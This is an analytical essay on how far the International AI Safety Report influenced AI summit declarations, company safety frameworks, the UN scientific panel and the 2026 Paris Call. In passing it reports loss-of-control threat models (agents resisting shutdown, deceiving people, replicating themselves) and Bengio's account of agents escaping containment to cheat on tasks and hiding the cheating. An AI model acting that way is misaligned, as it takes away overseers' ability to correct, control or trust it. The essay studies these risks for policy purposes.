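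The example in 1.4 is a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by bypassing safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Bengio and his colleagues discussed much the same thing as "loss of control", where society can no longer meaningfully constrain an AI system even when it is clearly causing harm.

Experts were much more hesitant about loss of control than a reader of 1.4 would guess. They broadly agreed that the models of the time were too limited to pose a significant risk of it, but they disagreed about the future. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. The disagreement was difficult to resolve because there was no agreed method for estimating the probability.

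Part of the theoretical case came from mathematical models of idealised agents. In these models, an agent that plans well enough will often gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help it achieve whatever goal it has. Most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal, but developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. Experimental support was weak, though researchers had documented a few systems that learned to create false beliefs in people because doing so was useful.

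The ministers conveyed some of this uncertainty in 1.4, where they noted the importance of gathering more data on models that can act with a high degree of independence. But they did not mention that experts disagreed, or that current models were too limited to escape control, which was the part of the report that would have been most useful to another government deciding how urgently to act. This omission does not contradict the report, because the ministers were describing how bad an outcome could be and not how likely it was.

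Paragraph 1.4 also contains the closest verbal match in any of the three texts. The ministers wrote of "autonomous replication and adaptation", and Bengio and his colleagues listed the ability to "autonomously replicate and adapt" among the capabilities that would make loss of control more likely. The phrase is unusual enough to suggest a connection, but the interim report cites earlier research for it, so the ministers may have taken it from another source. The same doubt applies to almost any verbal match with the report. Bengio's brief excluded new research, so most of the technical terms he and his writers used were already in use.

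The ministers did not mention AI-assisted cyberattacks, although the evidence for them was firmer than the evidence for loss of control. Bengio and his colleagues reported that models could already hack a very insecure website on their own, but could not manage longer, multi-step attacks. The ministers seem to have chosen their examples by the severity of the possible harm rather than the strength of the evidence.

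### What Paris and New Delhi kept

The Seoul ministers' text already covered retraining, energy footprints and digital divides, along with weapons and loss of control. At the next two summits, in France and India, governments kept the subjects of jobs, energy and access but dropped weapons and loss of control, the most severe risks.

Three subjects fit this pattern less well. Market concentration appears only in Paris. Evaluation still appears in some form, because the Paris Statement lists audit among the projects its public-interest platform would support, and the New Delhi signatories recognised a shared collection of benchmarks. Governments did not mention in either case that existing tests were unreliable. On cyberattacks, the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs contains only the phrase "security in AI systems", which most naturally means protecting the systems themselves.

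The evidence on weapons and cyberattacks grew much stronger over the same period. The International AI Safety Report 2026 said that an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. In a cybersecurity competition, an AI system had found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. One developer had reported that an attacker used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of breaking into a network, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

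The 2026 edition also reports that trials of whether AI helped people with tasks similar to making biological weapons had given mixed results, and that attackers still had to obtain equipment and regulated materials. Even so, the evidence was stronger in February 2026 than in May 2024, yet governments named these weapons only in the earlier text. If the report's findings had determined which subjects governments mentioned, biological weapons should have been named in 2026 rather than in 2024.

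Governments could also raise the same subject as the report for a different reason. In Paris, they presented "avoiding market concentration" as a condition for innovation to thrive, which is a point about competition. The interim report also warned that leading models cost so much to develop that only a few companies could build them, and that if many banks or hospitals depended on the same model, a single flaw could disrupt them all at once. The Paris signatories did not mention this danger.

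The match in Paris was closer on jobs. The signatories recognised a need for better shared knowledge of AI's effects on the job market and planned a network of observatories to supply it. The interim report included an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, but economists disagreed about whether the effects over the next decade would be modest or large. Reading this might reasonably have led a government to collect more data, but so might reading almost anything else on the subject.

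### Why a shared subject is weak evidence of influence

A match between the report and a summit text or company commitment is evidence that the drafters used the report only if they would have been less likely to write the same thing without it. For example, if officials would mention jobs in nine out of ten statements on AI whether or not they had read the report, a mention of jobs would be almost no evidence that they had read it.

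Governments would very likely have addressed most of the eight subjects without the report. At Bletchley they had already listed misuse, control and cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI. Two months before the 2025 edition, the French government's outline for its summit included work and the environment on the agenda. India built its summit around seven themes of its own, including skills, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. At Seoul, the ministers encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips. The interim report discusses efficient hardware only in general terms, so the mention of low-power chips more likely came from the South Korean hosts, whose country is a major chip producer.

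The signatories at New Delhi recognised AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered environmental effects, but Bengio and his colleagues dropped them from the 2026 edition. A summit text can easily cover the report's subjects without drawing on the latest edition, and anyone who mistakenly compared the declaration with the 2025 edition would have found a convincing match.

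The summits can also influence the report. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites the Bletchley Declaration to explain its focus on risks at the frontier. A later summit text may therefore resemble the report because both follow the declaration.

Some matches would be much stronger evidence that a text drew on the report. One would be a term that the report introduced or is known for, such as the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt ineffective rules if they act before the evidence is in, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait. Another would be a distinctive figure, such as the interim report's projection that, if energy use kept tripling every year, the largest training run at the end of the decade would consume 90 terawatt-hours, more than half of what all US data centres used in 2022. A finding new to one edition would also help, especially if it was missing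 from a draft written before that edition was published and appeared in a draft written afterwards.

None of the three texts contains the term "evidence dilemma" or any figure from the report. Seoul is still the most plausible case of influence, because the ministers named the report in the same statement and all 27 countries had a nominee on the panel that commented on drafts. The wording of the Paris and New Delhi texts can be explained without the report.

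### What companies promised at Seoul

The promises companies made at the summits can be compared with the report in the same way. On 21 May 2024, 16 organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined them by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

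Each company undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The commitments set out in eight paragraphs what the companies would do:

- assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use (I);
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them (II);
- explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds (III);
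- follow a set procedure if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all (IV);
- keep improving their ability to do all this (V);
- assign responsibility and resources within the company (VI);
- be open with the public, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information (VII);
- explain what part governments, academics and others play in the process (VIII).

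The companies did not cite the report. They came closest in paragraph V, where they promised to take account of emerging best practice, international standards and "science on AI risk identification, assessment, and mitigation". That description fits the report, but also many other publications. The commitments do not list the severe risks, so each company could decide which ones its framework would cover.

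The idea of a safety framework predates the report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced it in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The interim report came out eight months later. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the commitments built on agreements made at Bletchley, voluntary commitments by companies in the United States, and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct.

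That press release quotes Bengio and identifies him as the report's lead author. He welcomed the promise to halt models that posed extreme risks, and added that voluntary commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". He was speaking for himself, since his brief excluded such opinions from the report.

The interim report was nevertheless as relevant to the companies' thresholds as to the ministers'. Because existing tests often missed hazards, a company could follow its framework and still release a model it should have held back.

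### What companies promised at New Delhi

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. According to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, the signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. All five foreign companies had also signed at Seoul.

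In one of the two commitments, the companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The purpose is to help policymakers understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The other commitment concerns how well AI works in different languages and cultures. Global Government Forum reported that companies and governments are to develop data, benchmarks and expertise for testing models in under-represented languages, with "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

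Fortune called these "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates them. A model that gives bad medical advice in Bengali because nobody tested it in that language is a safety problem, but the companies did not promise to set a threshold, hold back a model or do anything else about the severe risks they had discussed at Seoul.

The Indian government's description of the commitments, as quoted at some length by Global Government Forum, does not mention the report. But both commitments match gaps that the report's 2026 edition had identified two weeks earlier. It noted that models performed worse in languages less common in their training data. It also said that better access to data on real-life use would help in judging whether safeguards work, and that more research was needed on how risks vary across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

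This looks like a stronger match than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, but the commitments may also have other sources. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, says in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* that the emphasis on real-world usage data reflects its own recommendations. It attributes this emphasis to the declaration, but the passage is in the companies' commitments. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) attributes the language commitment to years of research and advocacy. The Seoul ministers had also called for testing methods that took account of cultural and linguistic diversity, in paragraph 1.6 of their statement.

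These accounts come from people who have an interest in getting credit, and they could all be partly right. They still weaken the case that the report influenced the commitments, because a reader who knew only the 2026 edition would probably have overestimated its influence.

Bhatia and her colleagues also describe the language commitment as a "clear, albeit nonbinding, requirement" to conduct multilingual evaluations. The Indian government's looser description mentions collaboration on data and benchmarks but leaves the methods open, so it would be difficult to show that a company had failed to comply.

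### The 2026 edition checks the Seoul promises

The clearest connection between the report and the companies' commitments is that Bengio and his colleagues later examined, in the 2026 edition, the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. They found that 12 companies had published or updated a framework in 2025, and compared the risks and safeguards in each.

The edition also gives the number of companies that signed at Seoul as 16, so a reader could wrongly conclude that 12 of 16, or three quarters, had produced frameworks. Two of the 12 frameworks came from Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. METR also counted 12 frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, but gives the correct total of 20 signatories, so the share was 60%. The eight companies missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and all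 three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai).

METR also counted how many of the 12 frameworks contained certain elements, several of which correspond to promises made at Seoul.

| Promise at Seoul | Closest element in METR's count | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk (II) | Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Measures to reduce risk (III) | Safeguards on deployment | 12 of 12 |
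| Security for unreleased models (III) | Protection of model weights from theft | 11 of 12 |
| Not deploying a model that is too risky (IV) | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Not developing a model that is too risky (IV) | Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Internal accountability (VI) | Oversight of the framework | 12 of 12 |

The companies were least consistent about the promises that could hurt their business most. All 12 described safeguards, but four set no conditions for stopping development. METR recorded only whether each element was present, not how good it was or whether the company followed it.

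The frameworks cover very different subjects from the later summit texts. In the 2026 edition's comparison, 11 of the 12 cover biological weapons or a wider group of weapons that includes them, and 11 cover some form of cyberattack. Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver explicitly list misalignment or loss of control, and three others cover highly autonomous models. None lists jobs, energy use or access to AI. By 2026, the severe risks from the report were therefore much easier to find in company documents than in what governments signed in New Delhi. As with the other matches, this overlap does not establish that the report was the source, since several companies had been working on such risks before it existed.

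Bengio and his colleagues found some evidence that the frameworks affect what companies do. Many rest on the "if-then" commitments that Vaishnaw highlighted in his foreword. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added protections to new models under their frameworks because of concerns about biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their models had reached the relevant level.

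Their overall assessment was cautious. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Outsiders had done little to check whether companies complied, partly because most frameworks were recent and there were no standard external audits. An earlier study had found that AI companies kept some of their voluntary commitments better than others.

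Eight of the 12 companies with frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are listed among the edition's industry reviewers. They therefore had some opportunity to comment on this assessment, though the writers could reject their comments. Even with that limitation, the report examined the companies' follow-up, which the Paris organisers had left out of the programme and the New Delhi commitments did not cover.

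Senate Bill 53, which California's legislature passed in 2025, goes further than any summit by legally requiring large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The companies that signed at Seoul had already promised to do much the same voluntarily.

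## Safety returns to the agenda in 2026, and the UN has its own scientific panel

Governments left the severe risks of AI out of the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, but a diplomatic text covered them again by November. In that text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a group of governments and AI companies committed to work on loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. The Paris Call mentions neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel, a newer scientific body that Bengio co-chairs and that published its own assessment in July.

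### A second scientific body

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, creating the Panel, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where UN member states discuss the subject with companies, academics and civil society. The Panel must present a summary report to the Dialogue each year.

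In February 2026, the Assembly appointed 40 experts to the panel for three-year terms. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists members from 37 countries. Eight of the countries are African, and two others, Russia and Iran, had no part in the Bletchley process. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The members first met in March and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

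| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The UK commissioned it in 2023, with the support of the countries at Bletchley | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | Over 100 contributing experts under one chair (2026 edition) | 40 members with two co-chairs |
| Role of governments | Each nominates an adviser, who comments on drafts | They appoint the members jointly, through the General Assembly |
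| Control of the text | The writers | The Panel, by broad consensus |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI (2026 edition) | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Formal audience | None, though each main version came out just before a summit | The Global Dialogue |

The Panel's main advantage over the International AI Safety Report is its formal audience. It is guaranteed a chance to present its findings at the Dialogue, although no government has to respond. Nobody at Bletchley promised to receive the Report, so each summit host could decide what role to give it.

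The Panel is also less exposed to a change of government. The United States did not nominate an adviser for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but two Americans sit on the UN Panel. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government, so their membership does not indicate US government backing.

The preliminary report covers health, farming, schools, human rights and child safety as well as severe risks in under 60 pages, while the main text of Bengio's 2025 edition ran to more than 200. The resolution limits the Panel to non-military matters, and the Panel's members concluded that they could not address the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military.

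The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page describes the new assessment as "first-of-its-kind", though the UK had already presented the 2025 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and his colleagues, as the world's first comprehensive synthesis of research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. In explaining what makes the Panel unique, its members write that other expert assessments are valuable but limited by "geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity". They do not name the International AI Safety Report there, but the criticism partly fits it, since only about 30 governments have nominated advisers and it has no permanent home.

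### How the Panel used the report

The Panel cited the International AI Safety Report as evidence for particular findings, which no summit text has done. Of the 386 entries in the Panel's reference list, two are to the report's 2026 edition and one is to its first key update.

The members cite the 2026 edition for the continuing progress in AI capabilities and for AI systems' gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite it in saying that, without independent testing, the public largely has to trust developers' goodwill. They cite the key update in warning that advanced models might help private actors with biological threats.

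They also adopted the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. The term is closely associated with Bengio's report and appears in none of the earlier summit texts. They don't cite a source for it, but it probably came through Bengio, who chairs one body and co-chairs the other.

Bengio's double role makes the citations weaker evidence of the International AI Safety Report's influence. But the panel's preliminary report represents "a broad consensus" among members from 37 countries, most of whom had no obvious reason to promote his earlier work. They found it a respectable source, at least for the points on which they cited it.

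*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The members still came close to making one when they wrote that "rapid and coordinated international action on shared standards" could reduce risk by preventing a race to the bottom between companies and between countries.

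### The Dialogue in Geneva

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged all leaders to use the Panel's "shared evidence to act together, and without delay". Delegates had only five days to read the report before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, one day more than the public had with the interim report before Seoul.

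All 193 UN member states could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers were among the 3,000 participants. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The American speaker, a White House adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth.

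In the consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank strengthening countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, explained part of the reason in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). He said that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries and that developing countries feared falling too far behind to catch up. India had organised its summit around much the same concern.

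The outcome reflected the governments' priorities. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit;
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system;
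- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

This list of the main points of agreement does not include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, nor does it mention the Panel's findings or the International AI Safety Report. Severe risks were left out even though the Panel had a formal right to present its findings, had a Nobel laureate and a Turing Award winner to present them, and wrote about catastrophic risk in its executive summary.

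Tanner and her colleagues summarise a discussion among policy specialists on 23 July. Some participants said that the Panel's preliminary report had helped the UN look beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Dialogue abstract and saw no clear next steps from it.

### What brought safety back

By September, the strongest argument for government action was what AI systems had done since spring. Within a few weeks of testing, advanced models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The United Nations report gives these figures and notes that developers had restricted access to the models because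 attackers could use the same abilities.

Leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, gave AI companies an unusually prominent place at their summit in Évian, France, on 15–17 June. They invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch, and their talks covered sharing information about incidents. But the most detailed commitments on AI were about protections for children, such as chatbots suited to a user's age. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not even mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own initiative on advanced AI. Tanner and colleagues also mention no reference to the International AI Safety Report, though their short summary of nine declarations could easily have missed one.

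On 21 September, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. This was almost certainly the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which France did not sign and the Paris Call later cited.

Bengio addressed the UN Security Council two days later. According to the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that in recent months AI agents had acted dangerously and against instructions, escaping containment to cheat on tasks, launching coordinated cyberattacks and altering their answers to hide the cheating. He added that the companies themselves admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solution.

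Bengio mentioned neither the report nor the Panel. A recent cyberattack gives diplomats a more vivid reason to act than a literature review does. He also called for governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, which he could not have done as chair of the report or the Panel. Naming the report in the same speech might have implied that its writers supported these demands.

Participants in the July discussion saw different international forums converging on the same list of AI risks, and attributed this partly to the International AI Safety Report and the Panel's preliminary report. According to the summary, speakers also said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the Safety Report, and that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. These are the most specific claims anyone has made about the Safety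 Report's influence in 2026, but the speakers are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any of them had worked on it.

### The Paris Call

President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part. Macron said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security". In February 2025 he had used a Paris summit to advertise France to AI investors.

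The French presidency released the text that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signatories use verbs of very different strength, as the table shows. The wording comes from the Dutch government's copy, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

| Subject | What the signatories want | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | A common framework for frontier models, focused on misuse and loss of control | They "are committed to" it |
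| Test results | Publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a public repository | They "agree" to it |
| Shutdown | Ways for developers to stop their models, including during training and internal use | Developers "commit" to it |
| Open models | Action against the removal of safeguards, without losing the benefits of openness | Developers "acknowledge" its importance |
| Large-scale damage | Laws that make clear who is responsible, including across borders | Policymakers "recognize the need" for them |
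| Incidents | Better reporting of serious cyber incidents and failures of control | They "recognize the value" of it |
| Whistleblowers | Secure and confidential channels for raising concerns | Policymakers "commit" to them |

The Paris Call was the most substantial text on severe risks that governments had signed at any of these meetings since Seoul. The Seoul ministers wrote about chemical and biological weapons and about models that evade human oversight. The Paris Call covers both and adds radiological and nuclear weapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also applies the promise of a shutdown mechanism to models that a company uses only internally, so developers cannot avoid it by delaying a release.

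In the section on incidents, the signatories first write of "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting, but then promise little more than to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

They also set no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc pointed out that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, because the Paris Call does not mention thresholds at all, two and a half years after ministers at Seoul planned to work on shared ones. Its signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but the promise has little effect in countries without such standards.

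The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers many of these subjects, including the need for testing methods that keep up with the models. The proposals are closer to Bengio's speech in September, in which he asked for independent evaluation and a shared system for reporting incidents. The signatories did not take up his calls for licences and compulsory insurance. Several of the ideas are older than the speech, so the resemblance does not show that he was their source.

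### What the signatories credited

The signatories write that efforts by "policymakers, researchers, and AI companies" laid the groundwork for cooperation, and give five examples:

- the Hiroshima process;
- the safety commitments that companies made at Seoul;
- the G7 meeting on AI in Évian;
- the Security Council meeting of 23 September;
- the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

This sentence credits researchers, but none of its examples is a piece of research. The International AI Safety Report and the Panel's preliminary report would have been obvious examples to include, and mentioning either would not have committed anyone to its findings. However, the word "including" shows that the list is not exhaustive, and it also omits the Bletchley summit, France's own 2025 summit and the New Delhi summit.

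Whether something appears on such a list depends on more than how important governments think it is. G7 leaders had left the Hiroshima process out of their texts in June, but in November it was listed first. France had not signed the Call for Control, but seven weeks later it hosted a meeting whose declaration cited the Call.

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is one of four civil society organisations in an early list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration names neither of the scientific bodies he helps to lead, so he does not seem to have made a mention of his work a condition of his support.

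The lists of signatories differ because the Paris Call remained open to new endorsements. The Canadian list of 9 November has six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Five of these nine countries (Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK) have a nominee on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel.

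The Canadian list also has ten companies. Five had signed the Seoul commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other five are Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Synthesia and Domyn. The Dutch list omits all four civil society groups, perhaps because it covers only political leaders and chief executives. It also omits Sakana AI, without explanation. The Canadian copy of the text leaves out "verification", which the French and Dutch copies include among the areas that need urgent results.

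The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. This limits what it can achieve, since American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The UK did sign, although both it and the United States had refused to sign the Paris Statement in February 2025.

### Plans for 2027

Governments can take up the scientific evidence again in 2027 at two meetings. The next AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley is due in Geneva, and the second Global Dialogue will be in New York in May. The Panel will write its next annual report for the New York meeting. Before then, it plans shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and how well existing AI rules work.

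Tanner and colleagues point out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York. The Panel's members serve until 2029, so unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, the Panel will lose the formal audience that distinguishes it from Bengio's other project, the International AI Safety Report.

The UK wants to take international AI norms to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover the two governments that matter most, neither of which signed the Paris Call.

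Publishing an edition of the International AI Safety Report shortly before the Geneva summit would follow the pattern of the past three years. But unlike the Panel, Bengio's team has no UN resolution requiring it to publish every year, and it relies on the UK to keep providing the secretariat.

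## Does the turn towards innovation show that the report has little reach?

Governments named the report twice at Seoul and not at all in Paris or New Delhi, while the summits turned from safety towards investment, access and innovation. A sceptic could argue from this record as follows:

1. Governments that value a report they commissioned will use it in the texts of the meetings for which they commissioned it.
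2. Their use of the report fell between Seoul and New Delhi.
3. The evidence of risk did not weaken in the meantime.
4. So commissioning a report and filling it with good evidence do not secure it a place in summit decisions.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because one summit that passes over a sound, commissioned report is enough to establish it, and Paris was such a summit. Premise 1 matters only for the larger claim that the report has little reach, meaning that it hardly affects what summits discuss, say and decide. Governments could have left the report out of their texts and still relied on it elsewhere, so the larger claim depends on whether the omission is good evidence of what they thought of the report.

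### Declarations may be the wrong place to look

The UK commissioned the report to inform policymaking, and nobody at Bletchley promised that summit declarations would mention it. In his 2025 foreword, Bengio hoped that it would help decision-makers ensure that people everywhere could enjoy AI's benefits safely. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the reports to inform a system in which government institutes test frontier models and the summits coordinate the work. Neither use would necessarily show up in a summit text. For example, a minister could have used the report as intended by reading it on the way to Paris and asking an AI company harder questions there.

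The declarations may also matter less than their solemn wording suggests. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo, describes the summits as a forum for dialogue and consensus-building without decision-making authority. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks in *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) whether the New Delhi summit's declarations would shape the UN's work in Geneva or end up as "largely ceremonial footnotes".

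The ban on recommendations gives drafters another reason to leave the report out, because they tend to name bodies that can do something for them. For example, the signatories of the Paris Call wanted to make tests of AI models more comparable, so they named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that do such testing. They had no similar task for the report, which reviews existing literature.

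These points only partly explain why governments did not mention the report. It was also barred from making recommendations at the time of the Seoul summit, where governments named it anyway. In Paris they named the UN Panel, which makes no recommendations either.

If the report works only through private reading and conversation, observers can't tell whether it has great reach or none. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that governments started the report so that institutions could act "in proportion to" the severity and likelihood of the risks. By that standard, discussion is only a means, and the report's supporters should eventually be able to point to a law, budget or testing requirement whose drafters cite the report. The best candidates so far are California's rules on reporting AI incidents and China's AI law, but the claims about both come from anonymous speakers.

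Another weakness of Premise 1 is that it treats governments as a single author. Most of the countries with a nominee on the advisory panel signed in both Paris and New Delhi, but they did not control the wording. A delegation can press the host for only a few changes, and it may care more about energy or trade. The UK had the most reason to press for a mention of the report, but Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, judge that its international leverage is limited because it lacks American influence over AI companies, the EU's power over markets and China's economic weight. The absence of a mention shows that no government both wanted one and got its way. Governments could have been indifferent, but several could also have valued the report and either failed to persuade others or never raised the matter.

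Governments are more likely to mention a report they value, so Premise 1 is reasonable as a tendency. But it is too weak to support a confident judgement based on two or three omissions.

### A fall from a low starting point

Premise 2 is correct as a count of mentions, but there were never many. The ministers at Seoul only noted the report, and the leaders named it in an annex as one example of the assessments they might use. No summit text, at Seoul or later, cites any of its findings. Governments had only promised to rely on the evidence, so their reliance on it could hardly fall.

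A sceptic can reply that governments made little use of the report even at Seoul, where the UK was co-host and safety was still on the agenda. This weakens the case that their use of the report declined, but strengthens the case that it was always low. Governments also had more reason to mention the report in Paris than at Seoul, because by then Bengio's team had finished the full version that ministers had said they were looking forward to.

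Other signs of support were more stable. Only one country left the advisory panel between the 2025 and 2026 editions, French and Indian ministers wrote approving forewords, and the UN Panel cited the report. Government backing barely changed while mentions dropped to zero, so the number of mentions is probably a poor measure of backing.

### Stronger evidence of risk, and a stronger case for access

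Premise 3 is the best supported of the three. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents in early 2026 could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The evidence on weapons and cyberattacks had also grown, and pre-release tests had become less reliable.

The UN Panel raised several of the same concerns five months later. Most of its members had no part in the earlier work, which matters because a report's writers are not the ideal judges of whether its case has grown stronger.

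A more interesting objection is that the evidence for other priorities also grew. AI had spread quickly but very unevenly. Brookings attributes the summits' shift towards adoption to much of the world wanting to take part in AI, and to a fear that economic barriers, regulation or unsuitable systems would shut people out. A government could accept everything in the report about biological weapons and still want a summit in New Delhi to be mainly about access. This explains the New Delhi Declaration's emphasis, but not why a text that covers seven areas of work leaves out the risks entirely.

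### Rival explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations for the summits' change of direction. Each implies a prediction about which texts would name the report, and the table compares these predictions with what happened. Although the Paris Call was not part of the summit series, it is a useful test because safety was back on the agenda and the group of governments was small again.

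| Explanation | Seoul, 2024 (named) | Paris, 2025 (omitted) | New Delhi, 2026 (omitted) | Paris Call, 2026 (omitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host's agenda decides | Named: right | Omitted: right | Omitted: right | Named, since the subject is safety: wrong |
| More numerous and varied signatories | Named: right | Omitted: right | Omitted: right | Named, with only nine governments: wrong |
| The change of US government | Named: right | Omitted: right | Omitted: right | Unclear: the US took part but did not sign |
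| Publication too close to the meeting | Omitted, after 4 days: wrong | Omitted, after 12 days: right | Omitted, after 13 days: right | Named, after 279 days: wrong |
| The UN Panel takes the report's place | Report named: right | Panel named instead: right | Panel named instead: wrong | Panel named instead: wrong |
| Only the UK, as commissioner, secures a mention when it helps to host | Named: right | Omitted: right | Omitted: right | Omitted: right |

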